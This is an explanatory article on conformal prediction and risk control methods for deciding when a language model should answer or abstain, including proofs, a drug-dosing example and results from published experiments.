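# Conformal guarantees for when a language model should abstain, and whether they hold when users dispute its answers

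## Abstaining, yielding and overriding, and the guarantee conformal prediction gives

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. A developer picks an error level, say 10%, and uses a batch of past questions with known answers to work out how large the sets must be. The method suits language models because it requires no access to a model's inner workings and doesn't assume the model is accurate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces its earliest form to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik. Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators then developed the present framework, including the "split" version from 2002 that most practitioners now use.

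Such a guarantee might matter when, for example, a nurse asks an assistant for the dose of an antibiotic for a child of a given age and weight. The assistant answers 250 mg, and the nurse replies that this is wrong and that the dose is 500 mg. This is a *dispute*, a conversation in which the user rejects or doubts what the assistant has said. The assistant can *override* the nurse by keeping to 250 mg, or by acting on it if it controls the prescription form. It can *yield* and adopt 500 mg. Or it can *abstain* by giving no answer of its own and referring the question to a pharmacist.

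The best course depends on who is right, which the assistant does not know. It does harm if it overrides a nurse who is right or yields to one who is wrong. Abstaining avoids both errors but takes time, and if an assistant abstains in every dispute, any user can remove a correct answer by objecting to it.

A language model that chooses among candidate answers usually ends with a softmax, a step that converts its internal scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Say the figure for 250 mg is 0.81. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains why it is unsafe to read this as an 81% chance of being right, and so to let the assistant override whenever the figure is high enough. Softmax figures are the model's estimates of the probability of each answer, and nothing guarantees that they are accurate;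 training may have fitted them too closely to the training examples. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, describes language models as poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. The studies it cites for this run from 2019 to 2024, so the description may not fit current models. But even if a current model's figures were accurate, the nurse would have no reason to accept 0.81 until somebody had counted how often doses with a figure like that turn out to be correct.

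A statistical guarantee starts from such a count. It specifies an error rate chosen in advance, the cases over which the rate holds, and the assumption behind it. The nurse or her hospital can then examine the assumption instead of arguing about how far to trust the model. The guarantee bounds how often a rule goes wrong over many cases, but it cannot show that 250 mg is the right dose for this child.

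### Scores, calibration sets and exchangeability

A *confidence score* is any number that ranks a model's answers by how likely they are to be right. It need not be a probability, because only the ranking matters. Conformal methods mostly use a *nonconformity score* s(x, y) instead, which is higher the worse answer y fits question x. A common choice is one minus the softmax probability, so the answer 250 mg, with a softmax probability of 0.81, has a nonconformity score of 0.19.

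The *calibration set* consists of labelled cases (questions with their right answers) that the developer has kept out of training. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a model tends to fit its training cases better than new ones, so nonconformity scores from training cases are too low, and a threshold based on them would exclude too many right answers. An older variant, full conformal prediction, needs no separate set, but it refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is infeasible for a large language model.

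The guarantee also needs an assumption about how the calibration cases relate to the new one. Cases Z₁, …, Zₘ are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution is the same in every order. Formally, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to m,

(Z₁, …, Zₘ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)).

Here each Z is a question with its right answer, and m is n + 1, counting the n calibration cases and the new case. If the n + 1 cases were shuffled, nobody could pick out the new one more reliably than by chance.

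Independent draws from the same distribution p are exchangeable, because the probability of seeing z₁, …, zₘ in that order is the product p(z₁) × … × p(zₘ), which is the same whatever the order of its factors. But exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose 1,000 questions from a hospital's files are shuffled and 100 are drawn without replacement. The draws depend on each other, since no question can come up twice, but every order is still equally likely. A researcher who shuffles one pool of questions and splits it into a calibration set and a test set therefore guarantees exchangeability, while a hospital that calibrates in March and deploys in April can only assume it.

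A sequence is not exchangeable if, for example, the calibration cases come from one source and the new case comes from another with a different error rate. Suppose a model's top answer is wrong on 10% of ordinary questions and 40% of the questions that users dispute (the figures are made up), and we record only whether each answer is right (0) or wrong (1). For one ordinary question followed by one disputed question, the sequence (0, 1) has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while (1, 0) has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If there is exactly one error, it is therefore six times as likely to be in second place as in first. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sequence like this, with some draws from one distribution and the rest from another, to illustrate the permutation test, which compares the data in their actual order with shuffled copies. Such a test can detect a difference between two sources,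 but only with enough labelled cases from both.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The split version runs as follows, for an error level α.

1. Fix the model and the nonconformity score s without looking at the calibration set.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the right answer, Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. Put the n scores in increasing order and take the k-th smallest as the *threshold* q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
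4. For a new question x, keep every candidate answer y whose score s(x, y) is at or below q. The answers that remain form the prediction set.

*Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α whenever the n + 1 cases are exchangeable. The rule keeps every answer whose softmax probability is at least 1 − q.

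With n = 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, k is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that this score is 0.93, with no ties. Then the right dose had a softmax figure below 0.07 in nine of the 99 past cases, and the rule keeps any dose with a figure of 0.07 or more. If the model's figures for the nurse's question are 0.81 for 250 mg, 0.12 for 500 mg, 0.05 for 125 mg and 0.02 for 1,000 mg, the prediction set is 250 mg and 500 mg, which includes the nurse's dose. Although the model gives 250 mg a figure of 0.81, the assistant has no statistical ground for ruling out 500 mg, because the right answers to past questions have too often had small figures. With the same four figures but a different record on the labelled cases, in which the 90th smallest score was 0.60, the set would contain only 250 mg.

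The "n + 1" in step 3 changes nothing with 99 cases, but it matters with 100. The 90th smallest score would then give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target, so the rule uses the 91st. With fewer than nine cases and α = 0.10, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold is high enough and the prediction set has to contain every candidate. For drug doses, a hospital might want an error level of one in a thousand, which would require at least 999 labelled cases before the method could exclude any candidate.

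Angelopoulos and colleagues also give an equivalent form that evaluates each candidate separately, which helps in checking whether the user's own answer is tenable. The conformal p-value of a candidate y is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x, y). The prediction set consists of exactly the answers whose p-value exceeds α. The nurse's 500 mg has a score of 0.88. If 14 of the 99 calibration scores are at least that large, its p-value is 15/100 = 0.15, and it stays in the set. Right answers have fitted this badly, by the model's own score, often enough in the past that the poor fit is no reason to discard 500 mg, but the p-value does not mean that 500 mg has a 15% chance of being right.

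All of this requires a list of candidate answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or a table of the doses a pharmacy stocks. Open questions don't come with such a list, so a developer who wants prediction sets for them must first find a way to produce one.

### Why the guarantee holds

We give the full proof because it is short and uses the assumption in only one step. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the right answer to the new question, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

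1. By step 4 of the procedure, the prediction set contains the right answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.
2. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. So Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which is to say when Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower among all n + 1 scores.
3. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable, and the same fixed function s turns each of them into a score, so the scores are exchangeable too. The rank of Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to be 1, 2, …, n + 1. *(This line, and no other, uses exchangeability.)*
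4. The probability that the rank is at most k is k/(n + 1), and since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α.

In the example, this is 90/100, or exactly 90%. Ties can only increase coverage. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same argument in a few lines, but the equals sign in its last step requires distinct scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage is at least 1 − α in general, and exactly k/(n + 1) without ties, which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). So the sets are not overly cautious either, at least in terms of coverage.

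Line 3 omits a small step, from exchangeable cases to exchangeable scores. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) fills it in by considering only reorderings that leave the training cases in place. The score function depends only on the training cases, so these reorderings leave it unchanged and only shuffle the remaining scores.

That step is also the easiest place for a developer to break the guarantee by accident. Suppose she has two models, computes a threshold for each, and deploys whichever made smaller errors on the calibration set. Coverage can then fall below 1 − α even though the data are exchangeable, as an exercise set by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. Her choice favours a score that happens to suit the n calibration cases, and the new case played no part in that choice. She can avoid the problem by choosing between the models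 on separate data.

### Coverage with one fixed calibration set

The 90% in the theorem is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) states that the probability is over all n + 1 draws together and is not conditional on the first n. A hospital, however, computes one threshold from one calibration set and may use it for a year. Its coverage over that year depends on whether its 99 calibration cases happened to be easy or hard.

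We can calculate exactly how much coverage varies between calibration sets if the cases are independent draws from one source, a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and there are again no ties. The procedure uses only the ranks of the scores, so replacing them with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 doesn't change the coverage. On that scale, the coverage a given calibration set delivers equals its threshold, which is the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers. Coverage therefore follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 0.030.

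So a hospital with 99 calibration cases should expect its actual coverage to lie within about three percentage points of 90%, and should not be surprised by 86% or 94%. Under the same distribution, about 46% of calibration sets of this size give less than 90%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only the average coverage across calibration sets. For a nurse on a particular ward, that is rather less reassuring than "90% guaranteed" might suggest.

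Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. They also show how to calculate the number of cases needed to keep coverage within a chosen margin with a chosen probability. A hospital would need that calculation to guarantee something about its own threshold, rather than about the average over thresholds it might have had.

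### What "distribution-free" means

The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that its proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution the cases come from. The scores need not follow a bell curve, and the model need not be correct. This is very useful for language models, because nobody has a credible formula for the distribution of questions people ask, let alone of the mistakes a model makes on them. The guarantee also holds at every sample size, whereas many statistical results hold only in the limit of large samples.

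"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the calibration cases and the new case share it. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability, which is an assumption about the joint distribution of the cases. A threshold calibrated on cases from one distribution is therefore not guaranteed to work on test cases from another.

Coverage also doesn't make a prediction set useful. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is pure random noise. The proof still holds, and the prediction sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, because each is a random sample of the possible answers that is large enough to include the right one that often. A set that lists nearly every dose in the pharmacy can have the guaranteed coverage, but it doesn't help anyone choose a dose. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a set will narrow down the possible answers, since that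 depends on the model and the score.

Coverage applies to sets of answers, but an assistant in a conversation usually gives one answer or none. An extension called conformal risk control replaces coverage with the expected value of a bounded loss, which a developer can define to suit the application. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases, so it does not by itself give a guarantee for the cases that users dispute.

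It is unclear how often the assumption holds for language. Campos and colleagues call exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications. Their example is text generation, where most systems make each word depend on the words before it. This objection is strongest when the cases are successive words of one text. When each case is a whole question with its right answer, the assumption can hold, and shuffling a fixed pool of cases can secure it within that pool. It is harder to tell whether it holds for the nurse's question, because the hospital took its 99 calibration cases from its files whether or not anyone had disputed the answers, while in the new case a professional has just said that the answer is wrong.

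## What is proved about error rates when cases are exchangeable

Conformal risk control can bound the mistakes of an assistant that names one dose or none. The developer chooses a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse outcomes, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below a target α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that this works for any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold rises, provided the cases are exchangeable.

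### The rule and its proof

Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss in case i when the threshold is λ. No loss may exceed a known bound B, and at the highest threshold every loss must be at or below α. (There is also a technical condition on how the loss may jump, which the losses discussed here satisfy.) The developer takes the lowest threshold λ̂ at which

(n/(n+1)) × (average loss on the n calibration cases) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

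and uses the highest threshold if none qualifies. The second term accounts for the new case, whose loss nobody can see yet, by counting it at its maximum.

The proof compares λ̂ with λ*, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. Nobody could compute λ* in practice.

1. The new case's loss is at most B. So whenever a threshold satisfies the rule's inequality, the average over all n + 1 cases is also at most α there.
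2. It follows that λ* is no higher than λ̂.
3. The loss never rises with the threshold, so the new case's loss at λ̂ is no greater than its loss at λ*. *(This line uses monotonicity.)*
4. The value of λ* depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. Once we know which n + 1 cases there are, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* is their average loss, which is at most α. *(This line uses exchangeability.)*
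5. By lines 3 and 4, the expected loss at λ̂ is at most α.

If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. The rule is not very conservative either, since the expected loss is at most 2B/(n+1) below α when draws are independent and losses are non-negative and have zero probability of jumping at any fixed threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, using the share of polyp pixels that the model missed as the loss. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

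Without monotonicity, line 3 fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss for which the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Two papers weaken this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses monotonicity to show that the rule is stable, meaning here that leaving the new case out of the calculation doesn't increase the loss on that case. Stability then gives risk control, so any other way of establishing stability would also work. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the choice to a finite grid of thresholds and obtains guarantees that are useful if the calibration set is large relative to the grid.

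### The loss "answered and wrong"

For an assistant that can abstain, an obvious loss is 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. This loss meets the conditions with B = 1, since raising the threshold can only replace answers with abstentions, which never increases the loss. The expected loss is the probability that the assistant answers a new question and gets it wrong, which we call the *joint error rate*.

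Suppose the hospital has 500 labelled cases and wants a joint error rate of at most 5%. If w wrong answers score above the threshold, the rule requires (w + 1)/501 ≤ 0.05. Since 25/501 is just under 0.05 and 26/501 is above it, the rule allows at most 24 wrong answers. To find the threshold, the hospital ranks its wrong calibration answers by confidence and sets the threshold at the score of the 25th. (If there are fewer than 25, the assistant may answer everything.)

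A new question produces an error only if the assistant's answer is wrong and scores higher than the 25th most confident wrong answer in the other 500 cases. The new case would then be among the 25 most confident wrong answers in all 501 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 25/501.

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues notes that this guarantee, like the one for coverage, is marginal. It therefore holds on average over calibration sets, and the joint error rate varies from one set to another. With 500 calibration cases, independent draws and plentiful wrong answers, that rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point around 5%.

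There is a bigger problem with the joint error rate, which is that abstentions count as successes. Suppose the assistant answered only 100 of the 500 cases, and 24 of those answers were wrong. The joint error rate on the calibration set is 24/500, or 4.8%, and the rule is satisfied. But 24% of the answers it gave were wrong. In general,

P(answered and wrong) = P(answered) × P(wrong, given that it answered),

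so a low answer rate can hide a high error rate among answers. A nurse who has just received an answer has no use for the 400 questions on which the assistant gave none. What she needs to know is how often the answers it does give are wrong.

The same confusion arises with prediction sets. If a system runs conformal prediction at an error level of 10% and answers only when the set contains a single answer, the error rate among those answers need not be 10%. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows this for questions with two possible answers, and shows that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for the error rate of single-answer sets. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all the errors come from the other sets. If no set is empty and 40% of sets contain one answer, an overall error rate of 10% means that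 25% of the single answers are wrong.

### Why conformal risk control does not bound the error rate among answers

A limit on the error rate among answers can be written as a condition on expected loss, but the loss is not monotone in the threshold. Suppose an abstention has a loss of 0, a wrong answer 1 − α, and a right answer −α. The expected loss at a fixed threshold is then at most zero exactly when the error rate among answers is at most α. But when a higher threshold turns a right answer into an abstention, the loss rises from −α to 0.

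The error rate among answers can go up as the confidence threshold rises. If the assistant makes 24 errors in its 100 most confident answers, four of them may well be in the top ten, in which case raising the threshold to keep only those ten would increase the error rate from 24% to 40%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest handling non-monotone losses in general by replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at any higher threshold, then applying the usual rule. Here, that would set the loss of every right answer to zero. Right answers could then no longer offset wrong ones, so no threshold would satisfy the inequality with a target of zero, and the assistant would abstain on everything. The method only helps when the loss is already nearly monotone.

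### Learn then Test

The standard way to control the error rate among answers is to treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which works as follows for an assistant that may abstain.

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds, from the strictest to the most permissive, before looking at which calibration answers are wrong.
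2. At the first threshold, count the answers m and the wrong answers w on the calibration set.
3. Compute a p-value: the probability of seeing w or fewer errors in m answers if the true error rate among answers were exactly α. The binomial distribution gives this exactly.
4. If the p-value is at most δ, a failure probability chosen in advance, certify the threshold and go on to the next. Otherwise stop.
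5. Use the most permissive threshold that passed.

This test is much stricter than the joint rule. With a target of 5% and δ = 10%, a threshold that yields 100 answers passes with one error (p-value 3.7%) but not with two (11.8%). The joint rule would have allowed 24 errors.

Statisticians call the ordered procedure *fixed-sequence testing*. Testing many thresholds and picking the best would usually require a correction, because each test adds a chance of accepting a threshold whose error rate is too high. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 200 thresholds, one with no errors would need 149 answers to pass, compared with 45 for a single test.

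Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. The procedure stops at the first failure, so it can't certify any threshold whose true error rate among answers is above α without certifying the first such threshold in the list. That threshold passes its test with probability at most δ, so the probability of certifying any bad threshold is also at most δ. This holds even if the error rate doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises.

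The order in which thresholds are tested affects how often the procedure succeeds. The strictest thresholds produce very few answers, and with a 5% target error rate, even 20 correct answers out of 20 give a p-value of 36%, so a scan that starts there stops immediately. The developer therefore has to start at a threshold that produces enough answers, and choose it without looking at the errors.

### Why the guarantee comes with a probability of 1 − δ

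Learn then Test guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold it certifies has an error rate among answers of at most α. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this error rate is an average over one new case. The 1 − δ probability is over calibration sets.

Conformal risk control needs no δ because line 4 of its proof uses the fact that a randomly chosen case has an expected loss equal to the average. No equally simple fact holds for a ratio such as the error rate among answers, because the number of answers in the denominator depends on the threshold, which in turn depends on the calibration cases. Learn then Test therefore works with each threshold separately. The error rate among answers at a fixed threshold is a fixed number, but an unlucky calibration set may contain few of the model's confident mistakes and make a threshold with an error rate above α look good. No finite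 calibration set rules this out, though the developer can limit how often it happens.

If many hospitals each calibrated on an independent sample with δ = 10%, on average at most one in ten would get a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target α. The others would have an error rate at or below α as long as their questions kept coming from the same source.

But the failures that δ allows can happen in practice. In one image experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the method to control two error rates at once. They report that the procedure exceeded its targets in 10% of random splits, exactly the failure rate they had allowed.

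Learn then Test also assumes that cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that conformal risk control needs. To see why exchangeability is not enough, suppose a coin flip decides whether a whole batch of cases, past and new, has an error rate of 0% or 20%. The cases are exchangeable and the overall error rate is 10%, yet half of all calibration sets contain no errors and would, if large enough, pass a test for a 5% target.

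### Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

Equivalently, each test can compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answers and certify the threshold if the bound is at most α. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares three of the available bounds.

The Hoeffding bound uses only the average loss and the number of answers, and allows for the largest variance the loss could have. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance in the data, which makes it tighter when most losses are alike, but it adds a penalty that is large for small samples. In the betting method, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 and bets on each answer in turn that the loss will be below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the gambler's wealth has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so reaching it is good evidence that the average is below α.

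We can compare them by how many answers, all correct, each requires to certify an error rate of 5% with δ = 10%. The last three figures follow from Kotte's formulas.

| Method | Correct answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 45 |
| Betting | 95 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 |
| Hoeffding | 600 |

When every answer is either right or wrong, the exact binomial test is the obvious choice. The other tests are useful when the loss can be a fraction, such as the share of a patient's medicines that a summary leaves out.

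The Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting methods rank differently at looser targets. In one of Kotte's cases, a model gave 222 answers, of which 21.6% were wrong. The Hoeffding bound was 29.8% and the Bernstein bound was 31.6%. The betting method also failed to certify a target of 30%, so only Hoeffding certified it.

At targets of 20% and below, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80. These counts probably understate how many combinations the bounds could certify. Kotte's scan may start with as few as 20 answers, and with 20 answers none of the three bounds can certify even a 20% target, however good the answers are. The scan stops at its first failure, so some combinations may have failed because of where it started.

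### What the 2026 work on selective risk adds

An assistant can achieve a low error rate among its answers by rarely answering. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies an upper bound on the error rate among answers, a lower bound on the answer rate, and a lower bound on utility (the value of the answers minus a penalty for abstentions). All three bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If no threshold meets the requirements, the procedure reports that the target is infeasible.

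For the error rate, Yu and Liu use the quantity from the failed repair above, which is 1 − α for a wrong answer, −α for a right one and 0 for an abstention. They put a confidence bound on its average at every candidate threshold, so it doesn't need to be monotone. A Hoeffding bound on the same ratio needs a safety margin that grows with 1/π, where π is the lowest answer rate the developer will accept. Yu and Liu's margin grows with 1/√π, so at an answer rate of 4% the factor is 5 instead of 25. Their experiments are on images. On one set of street and household photographs, their method certified answer rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding method did, but on another dataset the Hoeffding method did better.

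Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply confidence bounds directly to language model answers. Their theorem is correct for independent draws from one distribution, but they state it for exchangeable cases. The proof relies on the error count being binomial, and the coin-flip example shows that exchangeable cases can violate this. The theorem also doesn't cover the algorithm they print. In the theorem, K thresholds fixed in advance each get a failure probability of δ/K. The algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores, tests each at the full δ, and picks the most permissive one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. A developer who copied it would get a threshold that looked certified, but its real failure probability could be well above δ.

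*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on the standard rule and still assumes only exchangeability. The construction controls the expected loss, so it makes the joint guarantee less conservative but doesn't bound the error rate among the answers given.

### The abstention floor

A better statistical method can reduce the number of answers needed for a certificate, but there is a limit to what any method can achieve. Let μ be the *base error rate*, the error rate the assistant would have if it answered every question. Kotte proves that if μ is above the target α, any rule whose error rate among answers is at most α must abstain on at least

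(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of cases. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let p be the answer rate. The answers given contribute at most αp to the base error rate, because at most a share α of them is wrong.
2. The remaining cases contribute at most 1 − p, which is what they would contribute if the assistant would have been wrong on every one.
3. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), and the abstention rate 1 − p is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α).

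The proof makes no assumption about the calibration set, the bound or the score. It applies even to a rule with full information about which answers are wrong.

In Kotte's experiments, a 72-billion-parameter model had a base error rate of 0.24 when picking out names in news text. For a target error rate of 0.10, the floor on the abstention rate is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. If 240 of 1,000 answers were wrong, withholding 156 wrong answers and no right ones would leave 84 errors in 844 answers, just under 10%. Withholding only 140 wrong answers would leave 100 errors in 860 answers, or 11.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family had a base error rate of 0.42, which raises the floor to 35.6% for the same target.

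A real score ranks some wrong answers above right ones, so the assistant has to withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones. As a made-up example, suppose a score sorts the same 1,000 cases into five bands of 200.

| Confidence band | Wrong answers in the band | Error rate if the assistant answers this band and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 5.0% |
| Second | 20 | 7.5% |
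| Third | 40 | 11.7% |
| Fourth | 70 | 17.5% |
| Lowest | 100 | 24.0% |

To reach 10%, the assistant can answer the top two bands and a random half of the third, which gives 50 errors in 500 answers. It then abstains on 50% of cases instead of 15.6%, and 310 of the 500 answers it withholds are right. This score is not especially poor. It ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. On the news text, the best score Kotte tried averaged 71% across models, and one based on the gap between the model's two most likely next words reached 54%. If a score carries no information, every selection of answers has the base error rate, so the only valid rule is to abstain on everything.

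Partial losses can raise the abstention rate further, even when the score ranks cases perfectly. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and the target is 0.25. The floor on the abstention rate is then one third, but the best possible rule abstains on half of the cases because few of the cases it withholds have a loss near 1.

A hospital can calculate the floor before calibrating, since it only needs an estimate of μ. With 1,000 labelled cases and δ = 10%, Kotte's allowance for sampling error lowers the floor the hospital can assert by about 4.3 percentage points, from 15.6% to 11.3% in the example.

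The μ in the formula is the error rate on the questions the assistant will face once deployed, which can be much higher than the rate on the calibration set, as it was in Kotte's transfer experiments between datasets. In the invented example from the first section, the assistant's top answer is wrong on 10% of ordinary questions and 40% of disputed ones. With a target of 10%, the minimum abstention rate is zero for ordinary questions and 0.30/0.90, or one third, for disputed ones. Any valid rule must abstain on more than a third of the disputed questions unless the score perfectly separates right from wrong answers after a user has objected.

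## Experiments in which calibration and test questions come from one source

Most experiments with conformal methods on language models take one dataset of questions with known answers, shuffle it, and split it into a calibration set and a test set. The shuffle makes the questions exchangeable, so the theorems already predict the average error rate. If an experiment misses its target by more than chance allows, the likely cause is a mistake in the code, a mistake in grading the answers, or a claim that goes beyond what the theorem proves.

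These experiments can measure how many questions a model must leave unanswered to reach its target, which the theorems don't specify. They can't show how well a threshold will work on later questions, because shuffling removes any difference between past and new cases.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score a model's confidence on an open-ended question by asking it the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree. A developer could instead use the probability of the whole answer, but this is the product of the probabilities of its words and shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a long right answer can score lower than a short wrong one. Their experiments use Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023.

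1. Generate the answer the user would see, with the model choosing its most likely next word at every step.
2. Generate ten more answers with random sampling switched on.
3. Ask the same model to rate how similar each of the ten is to the first answer, given the question. The number of ratings above a cut-off is the confidence score, called the *match count*.
4. Use conformal risk control to set a threshold on this score, so that the joint error rate (the probability that the assistant answers and is wrong) is at most α.

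A variant asks the model once how many of the ten answers mean the same as the first. Its score, the *expected match count*, is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. This replaces ten comparisons with one but requires access to the model's word probabilities.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. If all eleven answers to the nurse's question are 250 mg, the score is the highest possible, even if the right dose is 500 mg.

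### Calibrating the grader

Conformal risk control requires calibration answers that are labeled right or wrong. Labeling free-text answers takes a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference answer, and the rule can mislabel answers.

For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains at least half the words of the reference answer. This rule was wrong on none of the 100 answers they checked by hand. It was wrong on 13 of 100 for Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited some place, where the model often explains its reasoning at length. A common alternative that also penalises extra words was wrong on 45. For Temporal Sequences, they therefore asked Gemini Pro to rate how similar each answer was to the reference and counted ratings of 7 or more as a match, which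 reduced the number of mistakes to four.

They then bound how far such mistakes can make the measured error rate too low. The number of wrong answers is at most the number the rule marks as wrong plus the number it wrongly accepts. Wrongly accepted answers can only become rarer as the cut-off rises, so conformal risk control applies to them too. With four such answers among 100 hand-checked cases, the bound is (4 + 1)/101, or just under 5%. A measured error rate of 5% on Temporal Sequences is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. On TriviaQA the bound is only one percentage point.

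### What the 2024 experiments achieved

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences and 1,000 from TriviaQA. They held out 20% of each set for testing and drew calibration sets of various sizes from the rest, ten times per size. The table gives average results for the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

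| Dataset and target for the joint error rate | Score | Joint error rate | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 88.8% | 7.3% |
| | Expected match count | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| | Answer probability | 8.4% | 78.1% | 10.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 59.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |
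| | Answer probability | 3.8% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 86.0% | 15.6% |
| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16.0% |
| | Answer probability | 14.3% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | no answers |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |
| | Answer probability | 6.2% | 45.6% | 13.6% |

Every joint error rate is below its target, as the theorem predicts on average. All ten runs appear to share one test set, which may have been slightly easier than the calibration data, so the gaps between the error rates and their targets don't show that the method is overcautious.

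Agreement was the better score on long answers. With a 5% target on Temporal Sequences, the agreement score (expected match count) let the model answer 67% of questions, compared with 39% for answer probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, neither score was better at both targets.

The TriviaQA results also show that a stricter joint target may not make the answers a user receives more reliable. Runs that answered nearly everything had an error rate of about 20%. To reach the 10% target, a perfect score would have withheld half of the wrong answers, or 10% of all answers. Using the expected match count to decide when to abstain withheld 65%, and about a fifth of the remaining answers were still wrong, roughly the same rate as when the model answered nearly everything. Moving from the 20% target to the 10% target raised the error rate among the answers given from 16.0% to 20.5%.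 The test had only 200 questions (roughly 28 errors in 177 answers at the 20% target and 14 in 69 at the 10% target), so the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

The plain match count abstained on every question at the 10% target, probably because even a threshold requiring full agreement would have missed it. On average across the smaller calibration sets, all ten sampled answers agreed with the first on about 80% of questions, and about 12% of all questions had a unanimous answer that was wrong.

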